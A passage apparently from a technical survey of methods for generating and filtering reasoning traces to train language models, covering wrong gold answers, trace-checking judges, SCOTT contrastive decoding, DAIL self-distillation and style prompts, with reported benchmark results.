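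In one question with a wrong gold answer, you have 14 bags of cookies, with 28 cookies in total, and must work out how many bags you have. The dataset's answer is 2 instead of 14. One of the badly written questions, from GSM8K, is about a farmer with ten stalls who then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls". The question has no right answer, but a teacher shown its gold answer can still write steps towards it.

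These counts are minimums, since the method misses any question on which every model agrees with a faulty gold answer. They also depend on how strict the auditor is. Vendrow and colleagues found fault with 27 of 300 GSM8K questions. *KisMATH* (2025) followed up cases where a single model disagreed with the gold answer and found only 20 faulty questions among 1,000, 11 with wrong answers and 9 that were ambiguous.

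Training data can be far worse. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reviewed 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. One researcher proposed the corrections and another checked them.

Some errors are only in the notation. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes an olympiad problem whose answer is ½√x. The dataset's answer field has a stray comma between the ½ and the √x, so software that checks answers against it rejects the correct one. Answer checkers can also be at fault. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that the reliability of widely used checkers differs by as much as 41 points, mainly because of how they handle spaces.

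One remedy is to solve the questions again. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, reports wrong answer keys in its data. To check them, a 120-billion-parameter model attempted each question and a second model compared its answer with the key. One attempt confirmed about 80% of the keys. Four more attempts at the remaining questions confirmed another 8%, counting a single match as confirmation. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced answers in NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 problems, with a strong model's answers when a scoring model rated the strong model's solutions highly enough.

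Re-solving confirms only the gold answers that a model can already reach unaided, and forward generation could have supplied traces for most of those. The unconfirmed 12% in *Aryabhata 2* must contain both wrong gold answers and hard questions with correct ones. Answer-conditioned generation is most useful for hard questions, so discarding them to be safe gives up much of its benefit.

### What wrong traces do to a student

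Student models trained on wrong traces still do surprisingly well. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write many solutions to each training question. They then trained smaller models on the solutions with right final answers, the solutions with wrong ones, or human-written solutions. The table shows the best accuracy (in percent) that Gemma-2-2B reached in each run. Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, has no human-written solutions.

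| Training traces | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 29 | 17 | – |
| Model-written, right answer | 38 | 23 | 36 |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 40 | 19 | 16 |

On GSM8K, training on model-written traces with wrong answers worked as well as training on traces with right answers, and both worked better than training on human solutions. Chandra and colleagues argue that the model-written traces are closer to the student's own distribution, and that a wrong answer often comes from a single error in otherwise sound reasoning. Countdown was an exception, since every operation there has to be exact.

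Several other experiments had similar findings. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports comparable results from 50 traces with right answers and from 50 with wrong ones. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on a weaker teacher's traces. Training on right-answer traces gave an average score of 53.5%, compared with 50.3% for wrong-answer traces and 50.0% for all traces.

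In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student model scored lower when its training traces were filtered for right answers. Trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces, it scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Trained on only the 421 traces with right answers, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, which could alone explain the difference. The researchers also note that filtering removed many of the longest traces, which came from difficult problems. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared training sets of equal size, 31,600 examples each, and found no significant difference overall. Right-answer traces were better for easy tasks, and a mixture of right and wrong ones was 1.66 points better on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

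None of this shows that a defence of a wrong gold answer is harmless. The wrong traces in these experiments were mostly sincere attempts that went astray, with many valid steps along the way. A teacher arguing towards £9 has to make the steps themselves wrong. Chandra and colleagues came closest to testing this when they prompted Gemma-2-27B for thoroughly flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with right-answer traces in different proportions:

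| Share of thoroughly flawed traces (%) | Best accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23 |
| 25 | 18 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 75 | 12 |
| 100 | 8 |

Before training, the student solved 12% of the problems, or 17% with four worked examples in the prompt. Making a quarter of the training data nonsense lowered its score after training by five points, and training only on nonsense left it worse than before training.

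Wrong gold answers do clearer damage in reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward each time its answer matches the gold answer. Earlier researchers had reported that models learn nearly as well from wrong labels as from right ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the dataset.

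They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the labels that really were wrong. Accuracy was lower than with clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. The model did no better than when it was rewarded for any answer in the right format. The loss of accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Most of the audits of mathematics datasets put the share of faulty questions at or below 10%, so the loss there may be modest. On BIRD, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

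The wrong labels in the mathematics experiment were Qwen's own earlier mistakes, so most were active labels that the model could easily match. Random numbers, which a model should seldom match, did even more harm and left the model worse than before training. Unreachable labels can therefore do harm in reinforcement learning, whereas in supervised fine-tuning with forward traces, a question with such a label drops out of the training data.

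### A second model that finishes the trace

Chen and colleagues combined their length penalty with a stronger check, which tests whether a trace still leads to the gold answer without its last line. A second model can run this test by answering from the shortened trace. The check catches the spoons trace if the cut falls before the arbitrary subtraction, because the remaining steps give $x = 10$ and no reason to answer 4. It also catches traces whose reasoning drifts without reaching an answer.

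It matters a great deal which model reads the solution. Ikram and colleagues gave several models flawed solutions with the final answer removed and told them to continue the reasoning, mistakes included. The figures are percentages.

| Reader | Gave the solution's wrong answer | Gave the correct answer instead | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 |
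| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 50.6 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned for the task | 70.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |

The most capable reader was the worst at following a bad argument, because it kept fixing the errors. This helps when the gold answer is wrong. Opus would probably finish the trace for £9 with an 8, and the mismatch would show that the label is wrong. But when the gold answer is right, fixing errors lets bad traces pass, since a reader that can solve the problem alone will reach 8 even if the trace is wrong. A weak reader depends more on the trace, but it also rejects more sound traces.

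Ikram and colleagues used the small Llama model to check their 26,584 generated traces, and 42.9% of the traces led it to the intended wrong answer. The model scored only 70.2% on the test solutions, so many of the failures may be errors by the model rather than flaws in the traces.

### A judge that cannot see the answer

A second reader, like Chen and colleagues' filter, still lets "3 × 2 = 6, add 2" through. Catching it requires a judge, which can be a language model, to check whether each step follows from the question. There is a good case for hiding the gold answer from the judge and removing the final answer from the trace, because a judge that knows the answer is 8 may accept any tidy route to 8, and one that wrongly expects 9 may reject a valid trace.

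*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models miss errors in mathematical solutions even when they can see the correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) notes that a judge's verdict can also change from one reading to the next, and therefore checks each trace several times. Repeated checks help with random slips but not with a misconception that the judge shares with the teacher, which is a particular risk when both are the same model.

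A judge's scores also depend on what it is asked to assess. Ikram and colleagues asked theirs how closely each trace resembled a typical pupil's mistake. It gave 67.3% of the traces the top score, although it was told to give the lowest score to any trace whose reasoning was forced to reach the target. Only 42.9% passed the reader's test. A trace can therefore sound plausible without leading to the answer, and neither property makes its reasoning valid.

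### SCOTT: making the trace support the answer

One can also change how the teacher writes traces instead of checking them afterwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, found that of 100 explanations GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA, 42% gave no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Their own teacher was asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and was given "no" as the answer. It wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit, and that such a person would therefore not enjoy it.

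Their remedy is *contrastive decoding*. The teacher computes the probability of each candidate token $t_i$ twice, once with the gold answer $a^*$ in the prompt and once with either a wrong answer or no answer, $a'$. The difference is

$$G(t_i) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid q, a', t_{<i})}$$

where $q$ is the question (together with some worked examples) and $t_{<i}$ is the text so far. The teacher then picks the token with the highest $\log P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i}) + G(t_i)$.

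Suppose "fruit" has a probability of 0.5 under both answers, and "spine" has 0.2 under "no" and 0.02 under "yes". Ordinary decoding picks "fruit". Contrastive decoding multiplies each word's probability under "no" by the ratio of that probability to its probability under "yes". This gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "fruit" and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for "spine", so it picks "spine". With this method, the teacher wrote that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries.

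Annotators rated 100 explanations from each version of the teacher, the open 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX. The share that added new information rose from 65% with ordinary decoding to 82% with contrastive decoding against a wrong answer, and the share that supported the answer rose from 48% to 63%. Agreement between the annotators was only fair.

However, an explanation can support its answer without being valid. One example that annotators preferred asks whether a dozen pickles are good for high blood pressure. The explanation gives the recommended daily sodium intake as 2,400 mg and the pickles' sodium as about 0.5 g, and concludes that the pickles are bad for high blood pressure. On those figures, the pickles contain about a fifth of the daily allowance, which hardly supports the conclusion.

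Contrastive decoding also conflicts with the work on anchoring, because it favours tokens that the answer makes more likely, which Peng and colleagues treat as a warning sign. This bias towards the answer is probably useful for a yes/no question where the explanation would otherwise be irrelevant. In the pens example, it could encourage a trace built around the 8. And if the gold answer is wrong, a teacher that is better at supporting answers will write a more persuasive defence of the error.

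SCOTT's other component deals with students that ignore their own traces. This does happen. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes models that trained on correct traces and still often gave right answers after wrong ones. For *counterfactual training*, Wang and colleagues have the teacher defend a randomly chosen wrong answer $a'$, producing a trace $r'$. The student receives the question and $r'$ and learns to answer $a'$:

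$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{i} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

The sum covers only the answer tokens, so the student doesn't learn to write the bad trace. A keyword marks each example as factual or counterfactual. In the pens example, the student would learn to answer 9 after reading "12 − 3", which it can do only by using the steps.

Both components made the explanations of T5-3B students better predictors of the students' own answers, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. A student trained on human explanations scored slightly higher, but its answers depended little on its explanations. Replacing half the words in them with random ones lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only 1.1%. SCOTT thus makes a bad trace easier to notice, because the trace is more likely to produce a bad answer. It requires an extra pass through the teacher for every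 token, plus additional training data.

### Deliberately wrong rationales as negative examples

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*, also have a model write rationales for wrong answers, but use them as bad examples to train a scoring model. Llama 2 7B is given right and wrong answers, writes a rationale for each, then answers the question again with the rationale in view. A rationale counts as good if the given answer and the new one are both right, and bad if both are wrong. The researchers discard the rest and apply further checks, such as requiring a good rationale to mention the correct answer.

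A reward model $r_\theta$ then learns to score the good rationale $y_j$ above the bad one $y_k$ for the same question $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_j) - r_\theta(x, y_k)\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the good rationale scores much higher. The language model first trains on the good rationales, and reinforcement learning then trains it to get high scores.

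The final model beat a rerun of STaR on all eight datasets. The margin was 1.6 points on GSM8K (18.9% against 17.3%), 7.2 on MultiArith (a set of simple word problems) and 14.3 on CommonsenseQA. But training on answers alone reached 76.6% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 78.0% for the new method. Two of Feng and colleagues' three reward schemes also reward or penalise the final answer directly, so the bad rationales may not account for all of the gain.

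The weakness is that a good and a bad rationale can differ only in their conclusions. One of the prompts asks whether a pear would sink in water. Its bad rationale gives the pear's density, says that this is less than water's and that less dense objects float, and then concludes that the pear would sink. Every step except the last is the same as in the good rationale. From such pairs, a reward model can learn to recognise the right conclusion without learning anything about steps. Its training data would also include "multiply 3 by 2, then add 2" as a good example, since that rationale starts and ends with the right answer. If the dataset gave 9 as the answer to the pens problem, the labels would be reversed, and a sound derivation of 8 could be labelled bad.

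### Running code and checking proofs

A computer can check some things exactly. Running the arithmetic in a trace catches miscalculations, but "3 × 2 = 6, 6 + 2 = 8" contains none. Turning the method into a program that takes the number of pens as input reveals more. For 15 pens, the valid method gives £10, the specious one still gives £8, and "subtract 3" gives £12. But someone has to know that 15 pens cost £10, so this check requires more gold answers, or tests, than the dataset originally had.

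Programming tasks normally come with tests, and checking a solution this way is only as reliable as the tests themselves. Zhu and Kang mention weak test coverage in SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, as a known source of faulty labels. For database queries, the usual check is to run the query and compare its results with those of a gold query. In BIRD the gold query is often wrong, so the check can require solutions to reproduce its mistake.

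A proof checker, such as Lean, is stricter. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Given a correct formal statement of the pens question, it would reject both "3 × 2, add 2" as a proof of £8 and any attempt to prove £9. The hard part is getting the formal statement right. It has to include the assumption that larger orders cost the same per pen, which isn't stated in the question and without which even £8 can't be proved. If the person or model translating the question misreads the offer as 2 pens for £3, the checker will accept a valid proof that 12 pens cost £18. Many questions in these datasets, such as where Billy waited for his wife, have no useful formal statement to check.

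## Expanding an expert's full solution into detailed steps

A reference solution gives the teacher a method as well as an answer. If the problem is to find the price of 12 pens at 3 for £2, the line "12/3 × 2 = 8" rules out "3 × 2, add 2", which also gives 8 but by faulty reasoning.

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reference solution helps on hard problems. The study used 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, had failed 128 times each. The model reviewed a failed attempt, identified the first wrong step, wrote a replacement and continued from there 32 times. It solved 80 of the problems at least once when it could see the reference solution during the review, and 47 when it could not. When it continued from the wrong step without replacing it, it solved 29. Even with the reference solution, only 1.6% of the continuations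 succeeded.

### Why copying expert solutions can do harm

Training directly on sound solutions worked for the weak models of 2021, as Cobbe and colleagues showed on GSM8K, but it can work badly for a model that already reasons well. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on reference solutions, most written by people and the rest by Gemini, and then applied reinforcement learning. They compared this with reinforcement learning alone and with two other uses of the solutions. In one, the model rewrote its whole failed attempt with the solution in view. In the other, it corrected only the first wrong step and trained on its own text up to that point plus the correction. The first two columns of the table give accuracy in percent, and the last two give pass@8.

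| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| Reference solutions first | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 |
| Full rewrites first | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| Single corrections first | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 |

Starting with the reference solutions cancelled all the benefit of reinforcement learning. The paper's averages are 20.8 for the reference solutions and 21.2 for the untrained model, but they understate this effect because they include the training problems, on which imitation raised the score. Over the four test sets alone, the averages are 21.2 and 25.1, respectively.

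Yang and colleagues blame the style of the text. Of all the sources they compared, the reference solutions were the least in-distribution. To imitate them, the model has to shift probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, which makes its next attempts more random and gives reinforcement learning a poor start. Longer training would reduce the randomness but also overwrite reasoning habits that already worked. The corrections were typically shorter than 200 tokens, in attempts of about 7,000, so the model had generated most of the text in that training set. The researchers claim only a correlation between likelihood and results.

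Related problems occur outside competition mathematics. *Weasel* (2026) reports that training models to operate websites using traces by another model or an annotator sometimes made them worse. The remedy was to keep the expert's actions and have the model write its own reasons for them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a more extreme effect, in which ordinary fine-tuning makes a reasoning model stop writing complete traces, sometimes with no loss of accuracy.

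An expert's solution also leaves out the search that produced it. The writer may have tried three approaches and found two mistakes, but the reader sees only the approach that worked. A polished solution contains no examples of the trying, checking and backtracking that a reasoning model relies on.

### Steps that experts leave out

Experts also skip steps that their readers can supply. A phrase such as "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" replaces several lines of algebra, and a geometry solution may use the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls these omissions "thought leaps." To test their effect, the researchers deleted random steps, but never the final line, from the 395,000 worked solutions in MetaMathQA and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each version.

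| Steps deleted from each solution | Accuracy on GSM8K after 200 training steps (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.6 |
| One | 62.8 |
| Two | 60.4 |
| Three | 39.8 |
| All but the final line | 13.7 |

The score for three deletions is unstable (it was 27.5% ten training steps earlier), but the trend is clear. Random deletion is probably harsher than the way experts skip steps, since it can remove a crucial step as easily as a trivial one.

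The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find and fill gaps, and ran it on existing datasets. Filling the gaps in NuminaMath raised Llama's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.9% to 49.7%. The gain from MetaMathQA was much smaller, from 33.1% to 34.4%, and it disappeared when the added steps went into random places, which suggests that extra text has to go where something is missing.

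Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MathFimer*, tried a less selective method. Their model writes a possible extra step before every existing one, and a filter discards any that nearly repeats the step after it. With one widely used dataset, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on four benchmarks from 27.8% to 31.5%. Some individual scores fell in other runs, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH, which dropped from 59.8% to 58.9%.

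A model that fills gaps may also pass on its own mathematical ability, so as a control, Yan and colleagues had a model built on the same base write completely new solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Adding steps to the human solutions had raised the student's MATH score from 18.3% to 21.8%. Replacing them with the new solutions raised it to 29.3%, and adding steps to those raised it further, to 32.6%. Adding steps helped in both cases, but in this experiment replacing the human solutions raised the score about three times as much as adding steps to them.

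### Enriched Instruction Tuning

Instead of inserting steps one at a time, a strong model can rewrite the whole solution. Cai, Yang and Li (2025), in *System-2 Mathematical Reasoning via Enriched Instruction Tuning*, use GPT-4 for this. Its prompt contains a worked example, the question and the human solution, and asks for two additions:

1. a short plan that breaks the problem into simpler goals;
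2. the context and steps missing from the solution, without any change to its method, formulas or results.

In the prompt's worked example, Krista puts 1 cent in her bank on a Sunday and doubles the deposit each day, and the task is to find the day her total first passes $2. The human solution cites the formula for a geometric series, goes straight to an inequality, finds that 8 days are needed, and notes that Sunday is 7 days after day 1. The enriched version begins with a plan to sum the deposits as a series, find the right power of 2 and count the days. It then explains the formula's symbols, converts $2 to 200 cents, and adds that Krista started on a Sunday and that a week has 7 days.

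Cai and colleagues enriched about 7,500 solutions each from GSM8K and MATH. On average, the human solutions to the easiest MATH problems grew from 57 tokens to 240, and those to the hardest from 152 to 362. The enriched solutions ended in the original answer 99.7% of the time, whereas GPT-4 working alone was right 71.5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence of fewer errors, but it is weak evidence because the teacher can copy the answer.

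The table shows the effect of each addition on Llama-2-70B, in percent accuracy.

| Training solutions | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 14.9 | 67.3 |
| With a plan | 17.2 | 72.0 |
| With the missing steps | 19.5 | 76.3 |
| With both | 21.3 | 78.8 |

For the final model, the researchers sampled more enriched solutions from GPT-4, bringing the total to 70,000. The model reached 32.5% on MATH and 84.1% on GSM8K. The researchers describe the benefit of the extra samples as slight, but the MATH score is 11 points above the best one in the table, so either the samples helped a great deal or something else in the training changed. Much smaller models now score far higher on both benchmarks.

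No student in these experiments trained on solutions that GPT-4 wrote from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from expanding the human solution and how much from learning from GPT-4. Yan and colleagues' control suggests that learning from GPT-4 could account for a large part of the gain. The method also needs a full solution to start from. For datasets with only final answers, Cai and colleagues suggest having a model write brief solutions, keeping those that reach the right answer and then enriching them, but they have not tested this.

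### DAIL: the model expands the solution itself

A stronger teacher isn't always available, and for the hardest problems it may not exist. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter use one model as both teacher and student. Their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), first turns each expert solution into a detailed trace, then trains the student on it. They designed it for small datasets because an expert solution to a very hard problem can cost $1,000 or more.

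For an ordinary chat model, the first stage needs only a careful prompt. The teacher sees the problem and the solution, and must write as though solving the problem for the first time. The prompt forbids it to mention the solution, take shortcuts or use any intermediate result without deriving it, and tells it not to worry about length. The resulting traces were about four times as long as the original solutions.

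This prompt worked less well for models trained to reason at length. Their traces often cited the reference solution anyway, and contained fewer self-corrections. For these models, DAIL builds the trace from two copies of the model, one token at a time:

1. The student, which sees only the problem, proposes a token.
2. The teacher, which also sees the solution, computes the probability that it would have given that token.
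3. If this probability is at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise, the teacher samples a token of its own.

Mendes and colleagues describe the student as deferring to the teacher only when necessary. With a threshold of 0.8, however, the teacher has nearly all the control, because a proposal can survive only if it is already the teacher's clear favourite. If the teacher gives its favourite token a probability $a$ of at least 0.8, and the student gives the same token a probability $b$, that token enters the trace with probability

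$$b + (1-b)\,a$$

which is never less than $a$. The student therefore can't lead the trace anywhere the teacher would be unlikely to go. It can only suppress the teacher's less likely choices. Suppose the teacher would write "so" 90% of the time and "as the reference solution shows" 10% of the time, while the student writes "so" 99% of the time. The chance of citing the solution drops from 10% to 0.1%. This would explain why the procedure removes such remarks, but it's harder to see how it would bring back much of the student's own searching.

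The researchers also cut these traces off after 256 tokens, because complete ones can run to tens of thousands. A long-reasoning student therefore learns to start a problem the expert's way but never trains on a complete expansion.

### A loss with a good example and a bad one

The expanded traces can still contain rationalisations. Because the teacher has the expert's next line, it may force a calculation to reach it. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the student on these forced calculations along with everything else, so the second stage uses a different loss.

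It compares the student with two frozen copies of the original model. The teacher sees the problem $x$ and the full solution $s$. The other copy, called the negative reference, sees the problem and only a list of results, $\tilde{s}$, which a script extracts from the solution. For "12/3 × 2 = 8", the list would give the final answer as 8 and the intermediate results as 12, 3 and 2. A model in this position has numbers to reach and no reasons for them, so it should tend to jump from one to the next. Let $p_\theta$ be the student and $p_0$ the frozen model. For a trace $r$, the loss is

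$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \Big( D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x, s, r_{<t})\big) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{s}, r_{<t})\big)\Big)\right]$$

The average is over the problems and their expanded traces, and the sum runs over every position in a trace. The first KL divergence is small when the student, which doesn't see the solution, gives the next token nearly the same probabilities as the teacher. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the student moves away from the negative reference. $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term, and the researchers chose 0.1 by testing values on 100 other problems.

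Some algebra shows how strong the push is. Write $T(v)$ and $N(v)$ for the probabilities that the teacher and the negative reference give to a token $v$. At a single position, the loss is lowest when

$$p_\theta(v) \propto \left(\frac{T(v)}{N(v)^{\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

If the two copies agree, the student does best by matching the teacher. Suppose instead that the trace has reached "12 pens", and the next word is either "make" (4 groups) or "cost" (£8). The teacher gives each word 50%, and the negative reference gives "make" 10% and "cost" 90%. The student's best choice is then 56% for "make" and 44% for "cost", so the loss only mildly discourages jumping to the answer.

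DAIL steers its student away from words that a model would be likely to produce if it were given the results without the argument. SCOTT's contrastive decoding instead favors words that the gold answer makes more likely.

### What DAIL gained

Mendes and colleagues built two training sets. The first contains 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The solutions come from a community website, which often has several per problem. The second contains 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. A proof has no final answer to match, so neither an answer-match filter nor the usual reinforcement learning works on these problems.

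They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 417 AIME problems and compared it with models trained by reinforcement learning. Two of those models used the same problems, one with plain GRPO and one with the hints that Chen, Peng and colleagues add when every attempt fails. Another used GRPO on more than 40,000 easier-to-find problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad problems, BeyondAIME has 100 that resemble the hardest on the AIME, and the last two columns cover 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. All figures are percentages.

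| Training | IMO-AnswerBench, pass@1 | IMO-AnswerBench, pass@128 | BeyondAIME, pass@1 | BeyondAIME, pass@128 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 33.5 | 4.1 | 41.0 | 9.8 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 7.7 | 32.8 | 4.2 | 40.0 | 9.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO with hints | 8.0 | 30.8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 11.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO on DeepScaleR | 7.7 | 27.8 | 4.9 | 27.0 | 12.0 | 41.7 |
| DAIL | 6.4 | 37.8 | 4.3 | 46.0 | 8.8 | 63.3 |

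DAIL has the best pass@128 on all three benchmarks. Each problem got 128 attempts, so pass@128 is the share of problems the model solved at least once. DAIL raised the number solved by 17, 5 and 7. According to the abstract, the Qwen models gained up to 31%. The largest gain in this table is 11.6 points, or 22% of the original score, so the 31% presumably comes from one of the Qwen3 runs.

Two simpler methods made Qwen2.5 worse than it was without training: fine-tuning on the expert solutions as written, and STaR's second try, which gives the model only the final answer as a hint. Mendes and colleagues conclude that the model needs both an expert's method and its own way of writing, because on problems this hard it can't produce valid reasoning from the answer alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those two factors, since both simpler methods also used the ordinary fine-tuning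 loss.

The choice of loss also affected the results. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best scores on the 417 training problems, whether the student trained on the expert solutions or on expanded traces, but performance on the new benchmarks got worse. DAIL scored lower on the training problems but higher on the new benchmarks. Mendes and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the shortcuts in the text. Memorizing the training solutions over five passes would produce the same pattern, so the result is stronger evidence of poor transfer than of its cause.

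Another ablation separates the two parts of the loss. On BeyondAIME, the untrained model's pass@128 was 41.0%. Training with only the first term, which pulls the student towards the teacher, gave 44.0%, and adding the second term gave 46.0%. Pulling the student towards the negative reference instead lowered the score to 38.1%. The directions are what the theory predicts, but the second term accounts for only two of the 100 problems. (The researchers also tried having the teacher score the student's own attempts, which learned very slowly on so small a dataset.)

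### Shorter reasoning, with a limit

Mendes and colleagues trained the long-reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the proofs, then stopped each model's reasoning at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and asked for an answer. The trained models had about the same pass@128 as the untrained ones with roughly half the tokens. The researchers attribute this to the directness of expert solutions, which teach a model to avoid circling around a problem.

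Even the longest of these limits is less than a third of what Kim and colleagues' model wrote per problem without a limit. A student trained on 256-token openings may simply get to the point sooner, which helps when its thinking is cut short. These tests can't show whether the advantage would last with unlimited thinking.

For comparison, the researchers trained a Qwen model on traces from a much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B, keeping the same number of tokens per example. DAIL had a higher pass@128 at the shortest token limit, 18% against 15%. At 4,096 tokens it was behind, 49% against 55%, which is still a good result for a method that needs no larger model.

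### Many attempts against one

DAIL barely changed pass@1, the rate at which a single attempt succeeds. In the table above, it fell slightly on two benchmarks and rose slightly on the third. Reinforcement learning on DeepScaleR, by contrast, improved pass@1 but reduced the number of problems solved within 128 attempts. Results on puzzles follow a similar pattern. On small mazes, DAIL raised Qwen2.5's pass@1 from 13.5% to 20.6%, while GRPO raised it to 43.5%. With 128 attempts, DAIL solved every maze, while GRPO solved only 48%.

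A high pass@128 is useful if a tool such as a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out the right attempt. It may also make a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues use pass@k to judge this. Their corrections raised pass@k, and reinforcement learning then raised single-attempt accuracy. Mendes and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning after DAIL.

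Outside mathematics, the gains were small. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen2.5's pass@1 went from 34.1% to 35.1% and its pass@128 from 85.9% to 84.3%. For Qwen3, pass@1 changed by less than a point at every token limit, and pass@128 rose by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The pass@128 figures mean little here, since each question has four options and 128 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. They mainly show how much a model varies its answers. On a difficult set of healthcare questions, the overall score stayed at 0.16.

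The method's results also depend on the starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, improved on BeyondAIME by 4 to 14 points at every token limit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, stayed at a pass@128 of 24%, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. Mendes and colleagues suspect that the training problems were too hard for it. GPT-J had the same difficulty on GSM8K with STaR's hints. Providing a full solution evidently doesn't remove this difficulty, because a model can only fill in steps that are within its ability.

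## Prescribing the style, and matching it to the student

DAIL prompts the teacher to write correct steps in a particular style, as though it were seeing the problem for the first time. The same derivation can take two lines of algebra or two pages of thinking aloud, and a student learns to write whichever version it trains on.

### What a style instruction fixes

A style prompt can fix the order of the steps, their length, the tags around them, the voice and the amount of self-checking.

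Tags are mostly for software to read. *OmniThoughtVis* (2026), which describes training data for models that reason about images, requires one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer, so that a script can find the answer, check it, and discard any trace in the wrong format. SSR's tags also specify the kind of each step. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) prescribes tags and a boxed answer too, but controls length by sampling several responses to each question and keeping the shortest correct one. This probably also removes many of the traces with the most checking and backtracking.

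Voice is harder to specify, so one solution is to give an example. The prompt in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) contains a trace to rewrite and a sample of up to 500 characters in the target model's own style. The rewriting model must keep the trace's logic and final answer, and copy the sample's tone, wordiness and sentence structure but not its text. GPT-OSS-120B followed these instructions poorly, so the researchers had to reword them for that model.

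Other prompts specify the style in detail. One in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) requires the model to try a wrong method, state a specific wrong number, retract it with a phrase such as "That can't be right", and then solve the problem properly. RAVR's prompt allows backtracking, but this one requires a mistake on every problem, including those the model would have got right on the first try. Another prompt in the paper requires dense technical vocabulary and a formal name for every arithmetic operation. These prompts are not recommendations, since the paper is about making a model's output less useful for training other models.

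Here is the pens question in a terse style:

> 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups. 4 × £2 = £8.

And in an exploratory style:

> I need the price of 12 pens, and 3 cost £2. Could it be 12 × 2 = 24? No, that would make each pen cost £2, but £2 buys three. So I should count groups of 3. There are 4, at £2 each, which makes £8. Let me check. £8 for 12 pens is about 67p each, and so is £2 for 3. The answer is 8.

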